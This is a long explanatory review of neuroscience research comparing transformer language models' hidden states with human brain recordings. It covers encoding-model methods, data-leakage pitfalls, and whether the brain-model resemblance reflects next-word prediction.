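# Similarity between the human brain and transformer language models, and whether it carries over to task performance

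## The question, and what brain recordings and transformers measure

Transformer language models are neural networks that compute how probable each possible continuation of a text is. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and neuroscientists also use them to model the parts of the human brain that handle language. When a person and a transformer process the same sentences, the numbers inside the transformer predict part of the activity recorded from the person's brain. Evelina Fedorenko, a cognitive neuroscientist at MIT whose team compared many networks with brain recordings in 2021, said in *What Can ChatGPT-like Language Models Tell Us About the Brain?* that transformers "capture neural responses very well". She took this as a sign that the brain also predicts upcoming words.

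People are worse than transformers at guessing the next word, which one might not expect if the brain also predicts upcoming words. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess web text one small piece at a time, and a network far smaller than any current chatbot guessed right more often than every one of them. The brain's predictions may be worse than the transformer's, or they may be just as good but people can't access them when asked to guess on a website. It is also possible that the resemblance between brain and transformer has little to do with prediction.

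Arguments on this subject tend to slide between three claims:

1. The brain and the transformer represent similar information while they process the same text.
2. The brain predicts the text as accurately as the transformer does.
3. A person can use such predictions to answer on a test.

To see why none of these yields the next, it helps to know where in a transformer the predictions come from.

### From text to probabilities

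A transformer works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A common word is usually one token, while an unusual surname may take three or four. The network first replaces each token with a list of numbers, which is the same wherever the token appears. A stack of layers then revises the lists. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position draw on the positions before it, so "bank" gets a different list after "the river" than after "the savings". The revised list is the token's hidden state at that layer, and neuroscientists compare these hidden states with brain activity.

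The last step turns the hidden state at the final position, h, into a forecast. For every token v in the vocabulary the network has a list of weights, w_v. It multiplies that list with h, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. Then it rescales the scores so that they are all positive and sum to one:

P(v comes next) = exp(w_v · h) / Σ_u exp(w_u · h)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the output is a probability for each of the 50,000 tokens. Most of these probabilities are tiny.

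Pretraining, the long first phase of training, sets all these weights. The network processes an enormous body of text, and an optimization algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average surprisal. A token's surprisal is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it before seeing it. A token given a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one given 1/100 has a surprisal of 6.6 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it had faced 20 equally likely tokens at each step.

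Truth, style and coherence affect this sum only so far as they help predict what people happened to write. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that prediction is therefore a different skill from writing. A writer has to find one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to assign the right probability to each plausible one, and gains from picking up quirks of the text that no reader would care about. People write more coherent prose than GPT-2 but are worse at predicting tokens than networks of about its size.

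### Why the claims come apart

If someone replaced a working transformer's final weights w with random numbers and left the layers below alone, the hidden states would not change, so they would predict brain recordings exactly as well as before. But the transformer's next-token predictions would be worthless. Nobody could therefore infer how well a network predicts the next token from its resemblance to a brain. Likewise, the brain could represent a sentence's topic, grammar and meaning much as a transformer does without ever working out that one token has a 3 percent chance of coming next and another 1 percent.

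Good predictions do not guarantee good answers either. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) consider two ways to test whether a model expects a plural verb after "The keys to the cabinet". One is to give the model the fragment and read the probabilities of "are" and "is" from the output layer. The other is to put the fragment inside a question that asks which word is most likely to come next. A model with perfect access to its own forecasts would give the same probabilities both times, but across four kinds of test, the two methods gave different results for the six models examined. Reading the probabilities directly generally worked as well as asking, or better, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from plain continuation. Both methods used the same weights but a different readout, the step by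 which information inside a system becomes an answer, an action or a measurement. Hu and Levy connect the gap with the linguistic distinction between competence, what a system can compute, and performance, what it shows on a particular test.

The gap in scores between the two readouts shrinks in larger models, but the readouts remain distinct. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models on pairs of candidate next words. On passages from Wikipedia and the news, the larger models picked the right word nearly every time, whether judged by their probabilities or their answers. But a model's answers tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked those of a near-identical model, such as one trained from different random starting weights. So a right answer does not necessarily come from the probabilities the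 model uses to write text.

Asking a model directly sometimes gives much better results than reading its probabilities. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models on where the stress belongs in sentences like "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK". The small models did better when measured by their probabilities, while some of the larger ones did far better when asked to choose between two versions. Pasternak suggests that the probabilities are harder to interpret here because models rarely produce stress marks unprompted. A low score by either method is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

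This shows that good token forecasts can be present but unreportable in a system that researchers can check, but it does not establish that people have such forecasts. The brain has no known output layer to read, so researchers estimate a person's predictions with a cloze task, in which many people supply the next word of a sentence, or they substitute a language model's probabilities for human ones. The substitution, which *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) reviews, is convenient but assumes part of what is in dispute here.

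### What the instruments record

Researchers can read a transformer's hidden states exactly, but every instrument for recording brain activity misses much of it. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and human brain*, compare the main instruments roughly as follows.

| Method | What it picks up | Detail in space | Detail in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Blood oxygen, which changes after neurons are active | Millimeters | Seconds |
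| EEG | Voltages on the scalp | Centimeters | Milliseconds |
| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | Under a centimeter | Milliseconds |
| ECoG | Voltages on the surface of the cortex | Millimeters | Under a millisecond |
| Depth electrodes | Voltages inside the brain | Millimeters | Under a millisecond |

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures nerve cell firing indirectly, by detecting the change when active tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood. The signal peaks about 6 to 8 seconds after the activity. In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026) showed people sentences at one word every 400 milliseconds and took an image every 2 seconds. Each image therefore spanned five words, and the blood response to each word continued into the following images. The advantage of fMRI is that it covers the whole brain in small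 cubes, 2.6 millimeters a side in one well-known study of story listening.

Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) are fast enough to follow single words. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) lists an EEG set-up that samples 128 electrodes 1,024 times a second and an MEG set-up that samples 208 sensors 1,000 times a second. Both methods are less precise about where activity occurs. The skull and scalp blur the voltages that EEG measures but hardly distort magnetic fields, so MEG locates activity better, though it largely misses deep structures and currents that point straight out of the head. Researchers average the EEG that follows many words to obtain the N400, a response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word is less expected.

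Electrodes placed on the cortex (electrocorticography, or ECoG) or deep in the brain record activity precisely in both space and time, but they cover only areas a surgeon had a medical reason to reach, typically in patients with epilepsy or a tumor.

Nearly all of these recordings pool the activity of large populations of neurons, so a prediction that doesn't show up in a recording may still be in the brain. Conversely, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue in *Decoding the Brain* that an analyst's success in extracting information from brain activity is a poor guide to what the brain represents. The analyst reads out the information with a regression on a computer, which is not how the person's own brain reads it out.

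### The language network

Many comparisons with transformers concentrate on the language network, a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, mainly on the left, that respond selectively to language. Their exact position varies from person to person, so researchers locate them in each brain with a short scan. Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *The Extended Language Network*, used a version in which 772 people read sentences and lists of pronounceable nonwords, one item at a time. Both involve looking at letters, but only the sentences have words to recognize and a meaning to put together, so researchers identify the language areas by their stronger response to sentences. Wolna and colleagues also found 17 areas outside the classic network that respond to both written and spoken language, some of them in the hippocampus and the cerebellum. Even with these areas included, the network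 takes up less than 5 percent of the brain's gray matter.

Gao and colleagues scanned 52 people who read sentences and lists of nonwords under conditions that ranged from pressing a button now and then to answering questions about the content. The language network responded to sentences in every condition. Whenever participants had a real task, the multiple demand network, a separate system that is active during many kinds of effortful work, also responded to both sentences and nonwords. The researchers could identify what a person was reading more easily from activity in the language network, and which task the person was doing more easily from activity in the multiple demand network. They conclude that the language network mainly extracts information from the text and the multiple demand network determines the response.

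Naming the next token is a task in this sense. The answer probably has to pass through systems outside the network that extracts meaning from sentences, so a prediction made in that network could be lost before the person answers. People weren't asked to guess a word in any of the six conditions, so the results don't show whether this happens.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that one can study any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the implementation level is the physical machinery. One of Marr's examples was a cash register, which solves the problem of addition. One register may add decimal digits column by column and another may work in binary, and either procedure can run on gears or on chips.

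*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to transformers. At the computational level, it starts from the training objective, which is known exactly because people wrote it. A network that learned to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common string, even in tasks where frequency should make no difference. GPT-4, a model from 2023, showed this effect. It counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30, but 17 percent when the answer was 29, a less common number. Scores in the guessing game also belong at this level, because they compare how well people and networks solve the same problem without showing how either solves it.

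Reading times and the N400 give more direct evidence about the algorithm. Both vary with how expected each word is, and neither requires the person to state a prediction, so researchers can use them to look for predictions that people make but cannot report.

Brain alignment, the accuracy with which hidden states predict new brain recordings, is harder to assign to one of Marr's levels. Ku and colleagues list brain scans under implementation, since a scan measures physical tissue. Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, put similarity of representations mainly at the computational level, because two systems can hold similar intermediate results but use different operations to get from one to the next. They point out that hidden states from quite different designs, including older networks that process text strictly one word at a time, all correlate with brain activity.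 "Computational" may be an odd label, but Tosato and colleagues seem right that the comparison establishes only shared information. Marr's algorithmic level also includes the steps that transform the information, and a correlation does not test those.

The same limit applies to brain scans of people playing video games, and to decoders, the programs that infer words or actions from brain activity. Comparing many models can show whether those that resemble the brain more also solve the problem better, but it doesn't reveal the steps in between either. To study those steps, Tosato and colleagues propose disabling or stimulating parts of both the brain and the model and checking whether the effects are comparable.

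Brains and transformers are physically different. Neurons exchange electrical spikes and chemical signals, while transformers do floating-point arithmetic on silicon. Fedorenko, who was impressed by the fit with neural responses, also told Mesa that the way transformers are built is "very nonbiologically plausible". Her two opinions are compatible because the first is about the information in the two systems and the second is about what they are made of.

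## Predicting brain recordings from transformer activity

The usual tool for comparing a brain with a transformer is an encoding model. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) describes its two parts as a feature extractor, which turns text into lists of numbers, and a linear readout, which turns those lists into a predicted brain response. The transformer is the feature extractor. Researchers usually leave its pretrained weights unchanged and fit only the readout to brain data. They keep the readout linear, so that it can only weight the numbers and add them up, because a more powerful readout could compute information about the text that the transformer had not.

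### Fitting and testing an encoding model

*Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) used recordings of 102 Dutch speakers who read isolated sentences of 9 to 15 words. Each person spent about an hour in an fMRI scanner and another hour in an MEG scanner. The words appeared one at a time, for about 350 milliseconds each, with a 300-millisecond blank between them.

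The researchers then ran the same sentences through transformers and saved each word's hidden state at every layer. They cut off the input after each word, so the hidden state for "on" in "the cat is on the mat" contained nothing about the mat, which the reader had not seen yet either.

Researchers then have to line up the hidden states with the slow blood response. The standard method is to give the regression several copies of the hidden states, each shifted by a different delay, and fit the best mixture for each part of the brain. Caucheteux and King used five delays, from 2 to 10 seconds. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of people listening to stories, uses copies that span the preceding 4 seconds. MEG and electrodes are fast enough that the delayed copies aren't needed, so researchers fit a separate regression at each moment before and after the start of a word.

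All of this produces two tables. X has a row for each brain image and a column for each number taken from the transformer. Y has the same rows and a column for each of fMRI's small cubes, called voxels. Ridge regression looks for the table of weights W that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error and the second is a penalty on large weights. The solution is

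W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. The penalty is needed because the tables are often wider than they are long. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 1,600 numbers in each hidden state, while the larger experiment in one popular fMRI dataset has 384 sentences. With more columns than rows, a regression without a penalty can reproduce its training data exactly, noise included, and then do badly on new data. Researchers choose λ by trying many values on part of the training data.

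The test uses recordings that played no part in the fitting. Caucheteux and King divided their data into five parts, fitted the weights on four, predicted the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the recorded activity. Some researchers prefer the out-of-sample R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the recorded value, ŷ is the predicted value and ȳ is the average of the training data. An R² of 0.09 means the model's squared error is 9 percent lower than that of always predicting ȳ. R² is negative if the model's squared error is higher.

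### The noise ceiling

No model can predict the random part of a recording, so researchers estimate the highest score a model could get. One way is to play a person the same story several times and measure how similar the recordings are. Another is to predict one person's brain activity from the other participants', as Caucheteux and King did.

If an encoding model reaches a correlation of 0.3 in some voxel, it explains 9 percent of the variance (0.3 squared). If the noise ceiling is a correlation of 0.6, only 36 percent of the variance was explainable, so the model has explained a quarter of the explainable variance. *SCRIBE* divides the correlations without squaring them, which would give 0.5 for the same result.

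The adjustment can be very large. Caucheteux and King predicted fMRI responses from hidden states of a middle layer, and the correlation averaged over the whole brain was 0.048, or about 0.2 percent of the variance. But their ceiling was only 0.060, so the hidden states accounted for 64 percent of the explainable variance. The raw correlations are so low because the researchers predicted single responses in single voxels, including many that hardly respond to language.

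Their MEG correlation was 0.041, about twice the ceiling of 0.020, which would be impossible if the ceiling were a true maximum. Other people's recordings are noisy too, and heads differ in shape and in how they sit under the sensors, so one person's recordings can predict another's poorly. A score expressed as a percentage of the ceiling is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of the ceiling. The score also depends on which voxels the researchers keep. *SCRIBE* includes only those with a ceiling above 0.4, so its scores are not comparable with averages over the whole brain.

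### Representational similarity analysis

*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) uses both encoding models and representational similarity analysis, which doesn't require fitting weights. With 200 sentences, there are 19,900 pairs. For each pair, the researcher calculates how different the two hidden states are and how different the two patterns of brain activity are. The score is the correlation between these two lists of differences. It is high if sentences with very different hidden states also tend to produce very different brain activity.

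Similarity analysis fits no weights, so it cannot overfit, but it usually counts every number in the hidden state equally. A transformer that held the relevant information in 50 of its 1,600 numbers could therefore do well in an encoding study and poorly in similarity analysis. A good encoding score shows that the information is available somewhere in the hidden states, but it takes a good score from similarity analysis to show that the information shapes them overall.

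One worry about both methods is that lists of a thousand or more numbers might resemble almost anything. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) still found correlations between hidden states and fMRI after compressing the data to fewer dimensions, and also when using newer measures of similarity.

### Sentences, stories and conversations

Caucheteux and King trained 36 transformer designs on Dutch Wikipedia and found that the middle layers matched the brain best in all of them. In fMRI, the middle layers' match was 0.031 higher than the input layer's and 0.011 higher than that of the output layer, whose hidden states are closest to the next-word prediction.

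The researchers also used MEG to follow the match over time. They compared three sources of features: a network that recognizes printed words by their shape, the transformer's input layer, which ignores context, and a middle layer, which uses it. The visual network matched the recordings best about 100 milliseconds after a word appeared, in the part of the cortex that first receives signals from the eyes. The input layer improved the match most at around 400 milliseconds, in temporal and frontal areas. The further improvement from context peaked about a second after the word appeared, and the researchers suspect it came so late because their complicated sentences slowed people down.

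Each layer of a transformer brings in context through several attention operations that run side by side, called attention heads. Some heads specialize. One may link verbs with their objects, for example. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (Kumar, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) compared the heads with fMRI recordings of 63 people listening to stories of about 13 minutes. It used BERT, an older Google model trained to fill in missing words, which has 144 heads. The output of the heads predicted brain activity about as well as the full hidden states did. In most language areas, it predicted activity better than labels for parts of speech and grammatical relations did.

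Kumar and colleagues then looked at how much weight the regression gave each head in each patch of language cortex. Two underlying patterns captured 92 percent of the variation in these weights, and one of them correlated at 0.65 with how far back in the text a head tends to attend. Heads that draw on distant words got more weight in prefrontal areas and at the front of the left temporal lobe. When the researchers shuffled the weights among heads of the same layer, the two main patterns captured only 17 percent of the variation, so the result depends on how BERT divides its computation among its heads. The 92 percent refers to variation in the regression weights, not in brain activity. The researchers also caution that a model can predict the brain better than others without being a good model of how the brain works.

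In *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space* (2025), Ariel Goldstein, Uri Hasson and colleagues moved from stories to everyday conversation. They used electrodes on the brain to record four epilepsy patients around the clock as the patients talked with family, friends and hospital staff. The roughly 100 hours of recordings cover about 290,000 words the patients heard and 230,000 they spoke. The features came from Whisper, a transformer that turns speech into text. One stack of its layers processes sound and another produces words, so the researchers could compare "speech" features with "language" features.

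Correlations for conversations held out of the training data reached 0.50 at the best electrodes. While patients listened, the language features predicted activity at 135 of 644 electrodes and the speech features at 186. While they spoke, the numbers were 154 and 274. Hidden states from GPT-2, which processes only text, gave similar results to Whisper's language layers.

*Deciphering language processing in the human brain through LLM representations* (Schain and Goldstein, 2025) describes a different order of events for listening and speaking. When someone hears a word, speech features first predict activity in auditory areas, and a few hundred milliseconds later language features predict activity in Broca's area, a language region in the left frontal lobe. When someone speaks, language features predict activity in Broca's area about 500 milliseconds before the word, then speech features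 predict activity in the motor cortex, and finally in the auditory areas as speakers hear themselves. The study had only four patients, all in a hospital, so conclusions about individual differences would be risky, but it collected far more data per person than earlier electrode studies. *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain* (2025) fitted encoding models to fMRI recordings of about three hours of free conversation from each of eight Japanese speakers and found representations common to speaking and listening.

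In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) tested whether the order of a transformer's layers matches the order of events in the brain. Nine patients with electrodes listened to a 30-minute podcast. For each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, the researchers fitted encoding models at 161 time points, from 2 seconds before each word began to 2 seconds after, and found when that layer best predicted brain activity. In Broca's area, predictions from deeper layers peaked later, with a correlation of 0.85 between layer number and peak time. The correlations were 0.92 and 0.93 in two areas of the temporal lobe, though the 0.93 comes from only six electrodes. The researchers saw no clear order in an area close to the early auditory cortex.

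Neighboring layers have similar hidden states, so the 48 points behind each correlation are far from independent, but a separate analysis that allowed for differences among electrodes and patients also found the effect. The researchers also tested a simpler explanation, that early layers mostly represent the previous word, late layers the current one, and the layers between them a blend. They made 10,000 sets of artificial layers by blending the first and last layers in varying proportions, and the real layers matched the brain's timing more closely. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) reports the same relation between depth and timing for nine language models, in each of three people.

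Some early layers peaked before the word began. This could reflect prediction, but *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (2026) argues that relations among neighboring words can produce the same effect.

### When test data leak into training

Several influential results came from encoding studies that separated training and test data in a flawed way. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, found the flaw when they reanalyzed three datasets that Fedorenko's team had used in 2021: fMRI from people reading short passages, electrode recordings from people reading single sentences, and fMRI from people listening to stories. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, extended the work to more than 40 models.

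Each passage in the first dataset has three or four sentences, with one brain response per sentence. The earlier analyses split sentences randomly into training and test sets, so sentences from the same passage often ended up in both. This matters because brain signals drift slowly for reasons that may have nothing to do with the text. For example, if a participant gets drowsy during a four-sentence passage about beekeeping, the signal in one voxel might fall for half a minute. A regression trained on three of the sentences will learn to associate hidden states typical of that passage with a low signal. It will then correctly predict a low signal for the fourth sentence without having learned anything about language, a problem known as data leakage.

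To see how much leakage mattered, the researchers built features that contain no information about language. The features give each passage its own numbers, unrelated to those of any other passage, and make neighboring sentences within a passage similar. With random splits, they predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL, or better, in all three datasets. They also accounted for over 80 percent of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in the passages, over half in the single sentences, and nearly all of it in the stories.

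The remedy is to hold out whole passages, sentences or stories for testing. The artificial features then score zero, because they contain no information about a new passage. GPT-2 XL's scores fell but stayed clearly above zero. The change also reversed some findings. The early and late layers of GPT-2 XL seemed to match the passage data best with random splits, but the middle layers did when whole passages were held out.

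Kauf and colleagues reported using random splits and defended them on the grounds that the training data then cover a wider range of topics. A regression trained without any examples about animals may fail on a passage about animals simply because it lacked those examples. Hadidi and colleagues reply that the passage dataset has several passages on each topic, so researchers can hold out whole passages and still train on every topic. This seems to answer Kauf's concern for that dataset, but the concern would be harder to address in a dataset with one text per topic.

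Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 encoding studies that used other datasets and found that only one made the mistake of using random splits. *LITcoder* (2025) introduces an open-source library for building encoding models and cites this problem as a reason to standardize the procedure. *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026) later used the library on brain recordings of people listening to stories.

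### Untrained transformers, length and position

Even before training, when a transformer's weights are random, its hidden states predict brain activity better than chance. Caucheteux and King measured an fMRI correlation of 0.019 for untrained networks, 40 percent of the 0.048 they measured for trained ones. Some researchers took results like this as a sign that the transformer design is inherently brain-like.

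Feghhi and colleagues found a more ordinary explanation in the passage data, which is that untrained GPT-2's hidden states reflect a sentence's length and its position in the passage, and brain responses vary with both. GPT-2 adds a list of numbers to each token to mark its position. In an untrained network these lists are random but the same for every text, so the opening sentences of all passages get somewhat similar hidden states. A standard operation inside each layer also shifts the numbers slightly upward on average. When researchers sum the hidden states of a sentence, these shifts add up, so longer sentences have larger totals. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word count alone accounted for more than 98 percent of the variance that untrained GPT-2 XL explained. The untrained network did not add a significant amount beyond these two factors in any voxel or electrode.

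They applied the same test to trained transformers. It asks how much a transformer adds to a regression that already contains the simple features:

share accounted for = 1 − (R² of both together − R² of simple features) / R² of transformer

Suppose the transformer alone explains 5 percent of the variance, the simple features 4.5 percent, and both together 5.2 percent. The transformer adds 0.7 points to what the simple features explain. That is 14 percent of the 5 points it explains alone, so the simple features account for the other 86 percent.

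For the passages, the simple features were position, number of words and GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignore context. Together they accounted for over 85 percent of what trained GPT-2 XL explained. Position and number of words alone accounted for over 80 percent for the single sentences and nearly 100 percent for the stories. Adding GPT-2 XL to the simple features significantly improved predictions in 3.4 percent of voxels in the passage data and 4.7 percent of electrodes in the sentence data. Feghhi and colleagues attributed a small remaining part of GPT-2 XL's success on the passages to context-dependent word senses and sentence structure.

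Hadidi and colleagues are careful not to equate "accounted for" with "caused by". In the single-sentence data, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning. A feature that counts words will predict this rise, but so would a correct theory of comprehension. These datasets are also small and noisy, which hurts a regression with 1,600 features more than one with five. The reanalysis shows that the three datasets are poorly suited to distinguishing a language model from a word counter, but it leaves open whether better data could do so.

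### What remains after the controls

Better data seem to help. Caucheteux and King never split a block of five consecutive sentences between training and test data, so slow drift probably doesn't explain their result. They also compared trained networks with untrained ones, and training more than doubled the fMRI correlation. Pasquiou and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, likewise found that training improved the fit for people who listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince*. This improvement is better evidence than the raw score, because an untrained network already contains information about position and length. It isn't conclusive, since Caucheteux and King did not remove position from the hidden states, and a trained network might represent position in a more useful form.

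Kumar and colleagues held out continuous segments of each story. Their regression included the number of words and the number and identity of speech sounds, so that brain activity explained by these features would not be attributed to the transformer. They also gave BERT only about 30 seconds of text at a time, so it couldn't track its position in a 13-minute story beyond the opening. In some language areas, the attention heads that held the most information about grammatical relations also predicted brain activity best. This link disappeared when they used a BERT with random weights.

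The conversation study tested its models on continuous stretches of new conversation. Its patients talked freely for hours, so their speech lacked the regular four-sentence structure that a position counter can exploit. An earlier study by the same group, *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language* (2024), addressed another possible leak, in which the same word appears in both training and test data. It used recordings from Broca's area in three people and tested the regression only on words absent from the training data. The hidden states still predicted the brain responses, and did better than word vectors that ignore context.

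The match also holds across languages. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found it both inside and outside the brain's classic language areas in people who listened to stories in Mandarin, English and French.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026), a reanalysis of electrode and MEG data, reports the most negative result so far. Jia compared real hidden states with much stricter baselines than usual. Some were random numbers that drift as slowly as the real features, and others were the real features shifted in time so that they no longer lined up with the recording. The real hidden states did not beat both the ordinary and the stricter baselines in any of the 414 comparisons. But only 35 of the comparisons had a positive correlation to begin with, although other groups regularly find one in the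 same kinds of recordings. Jia's procedure did detect simpler signals, such as the starts of words, but it still looks like a weak detector of whatever the other studies measured. Jia does not present the result as a conclusion about all language models.

*Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) provides stronger evidence that encoding models can capture real features of brain activity. The researchers adjusted the weights of WavLM, a network that processes speech sounds, to predict the fMRI recordings of three people who had each listened to 18 to 20 hours of stories. They then froze the weights and used the network to predict electrode recordings of other people who heard different material. The adjusted network predicted these recordings better than the original did. Scanner drift, head movement and the layout of particular stories can't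 explain the improvement, because none of them carried over from one experiment to the other.

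## Whether similar activity means the same computation

If GPT-2's hidden states predict brain activity, the brain may be predicting the next word too, or it may share features of language with GPT-2 without predicting words. The first explanation fits predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its mistakes. Under the second, predicting text is a good way to discover features, such as topic and grammar, that any system needs to follow a story.

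The best-known evidence for prediction comes from Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*. They argue that GPT-2 and the brain both predict the next word before it arrives, register how surprising the word turns out to be, and represent the same word differently in different contexts. They used a 30-minute podcast in two experiments, a guessing game and a listening study.

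### The podcast guessing game

Goldstein and colleagues split the transcript into six segments and paid 300 people, 50 per segment, to guess every word. Participants typed a guess, saw the correct word, and then guessed the next one. The screen showed at most the last ten words, but people given later segments had first listened to the story up to where their segment began.

On average, 28 percent of the participants guessed a given word correctly. Someone who typed "the" every time would have been right 6 percent of the time.

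The researchers also compared GPT-2's first guess for each word with the most common guess among the 50 people. The group was right for about 37 percent of the words and GPT-2 for about 36 percent. Both were right for 27.6 percent, only the group for 9.2 percent, and only GPT-2 for 8.4 percent. The average individual was 8 points behind GPT-2, though GPT-2 had up to 1,024 tokens of exact text to work from, while people had ten words and their memory of the story.

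GPT-2's score also depends on the set-up. In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Inés Schönmann and colleagues later ran the largest GPT-2 on the same podcast. Its first guess was right for only 29 percent of the words, perhaps because the two teams prepared the transcript differently. Differences of a few points in either direction therefore don't mean much.

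The overlap between the words that people and GPT-2 predict easily is more informative. The share of people who guessed a word correlated at 0.79 with the probability GPT-2 gave it. When the researchers cut GPT-2's context to two tokens, the correlation fell to 0.46. The group's top guess matched GPT-2's about half the time, counting both correct and incorrect guesses. But these people were trying to guess the next word, and people might not do that when they are just listening.

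### Brain activity before the word

Goldstein and colleagues played a podcast to nine epilepsy patients who had a total of 1,339 electrodes on or in their brains. The researchers didn't ask the patients to predict anything. They fitted separate encoding models for moments before and after each word began. If the features of "monkey" predict brain activity half a second before the speaker says "monkey", the brain seems to already have information about the word.

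For this test, the researchers mainly represented words with GloVe vectors, an older kind that ignores context. GPT-2's hidden states would be a poor choice because they contain information about the preceding words, which the patient has already heard. At 160 electrodes in the left hemisphere, the GloVe vectors predicted activity better than chance from about 800 milliseconds before the word. Smoothing the recordings can make a signal appear earlier, but by at most 93 milliseconds.

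Neighboring words are related, so a word's vector also contains some information about the word before it. The researchers tried to rule this out as the source of the early signal in several ways, and the signal remained each time. They replaced GloVe with random vectors, one per word, which contain no information about how words are related. They deleted repeated word pairs. They also showed that a regression with the vectors of both the previous and the coming word did better than one with the previous word alone.

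One of their tests used words that GPT-2 guessed wrong. For example, after "our story begins deep in the", GPT-2's first guess was "ocean", but the speaker said "rainforest". In cases like this, the vector of the wrong guess predicted brain activity before the word was spoken, and the vector of the actual word predicted it afterward. People's wrong guesses in the game gave a similar result.

The researchers also compared the strength of brain activity with GPT-2's probabilities. Before a word, activity was stronger when GPT-2 was more certain about what would come next. After the word, activity increased with the word's surprisal, most clearly at about 400 milliseconds. Uncertain predictions tend to produce surprises, so the researchers statistically controlled for each factor when measuring the other.

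### Forecasts several words ahead

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, looked for longer-range predictions in the brain. They used fMRI recordings of 304 people who listened to stories for an average of 26 minutes each. An ordinary encoding model, which used the eighth of GPT-2's 12 layers to predict brain activity, reached a correlation of 0.23 in the best-predicted brain area, 60 percent of the noise ceiling.

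They then gave the regression extra information about words the listener had not heard yet. This "forecast window" contained the hidden states of seven consecutive words, the last of them d words ahead. The forecast score is the improvement it brings:

F(d) = R(current word and forecast window) − R(current word)

Adding future words to the encoding model raised its correlation score most, by 23 percent, when the window covered the second to the eighth word ahead, or about 3 seconds of speech. One would not expect this gain if the brain represented only words it had already heard.

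The best distance varied across the brain and was about one word longer in a frontal area than in a temporal one. To separate grammar from meaning, the researchers generated continuations with the same grammar as the real one but different words, then averaged the hidden states of these continuations. Information about grammar helped most at five words ahead and information about meaning at eight.

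The effect was similar, though smaller, with continuations written by GPT-2 in place of the true next eight words. This matters because a listener cannot know the true words in advance. Caucheteux and colleagues also retrained GPT-2 to predict the next word and also its own hidden state for the word eight positions ahead. This improved the fit to activity in several frontal and parietal areas by a little over 2 percent, compared with retraining on the next word only.

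If this interpretation is right, the brain predicts roughly what a story will be about a few seconds ahead, whereas the guessing game tests whether people can predict the next word. Someone could be sure that a character is about to get into trouble without knowing whether the next word is "the" or "his".

### How neighboring words can imitate prediction

Schönmann and colleagues offer a simpler explanation of the signal before a word. When someone listening to a Sherlock Holmes story hears "Sherlock", the next word is usually "Holmes". The regression therefore links the vector for "Holmes" to the brain's response to "Sherlock" a few hundred milliseconds earlier. "Holmes" then seems to be present in the brain in advance, although the brain has only processed the word it heard. Weaker relations between words have the same effect. For example, "tree" often follows "pine", and "goes" follows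 "he" but not "they".

Schönmann and colleagues tested this explanation by running the same analysis on data from something that cannot predict. They replaced the brain recordings with measurements of the sound's overall loudness and its energy in eight frequency bands. The vector of a coming word predicted the sound of the words before it. In natural speech, the effect was stronger for predictable words, the other result that Goldstein and colleagues had taken as a sign of prediction. Both effects also appeared when the researchers replaced the brain recordings with the word vectors themselves.

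A voice recording contains some traces of prediction, because speakers know what they are about to say and may pronounce a word differently depending on what follows. But a brain that only tracked the sound would pick up the same traces, so they don't support the original argument.

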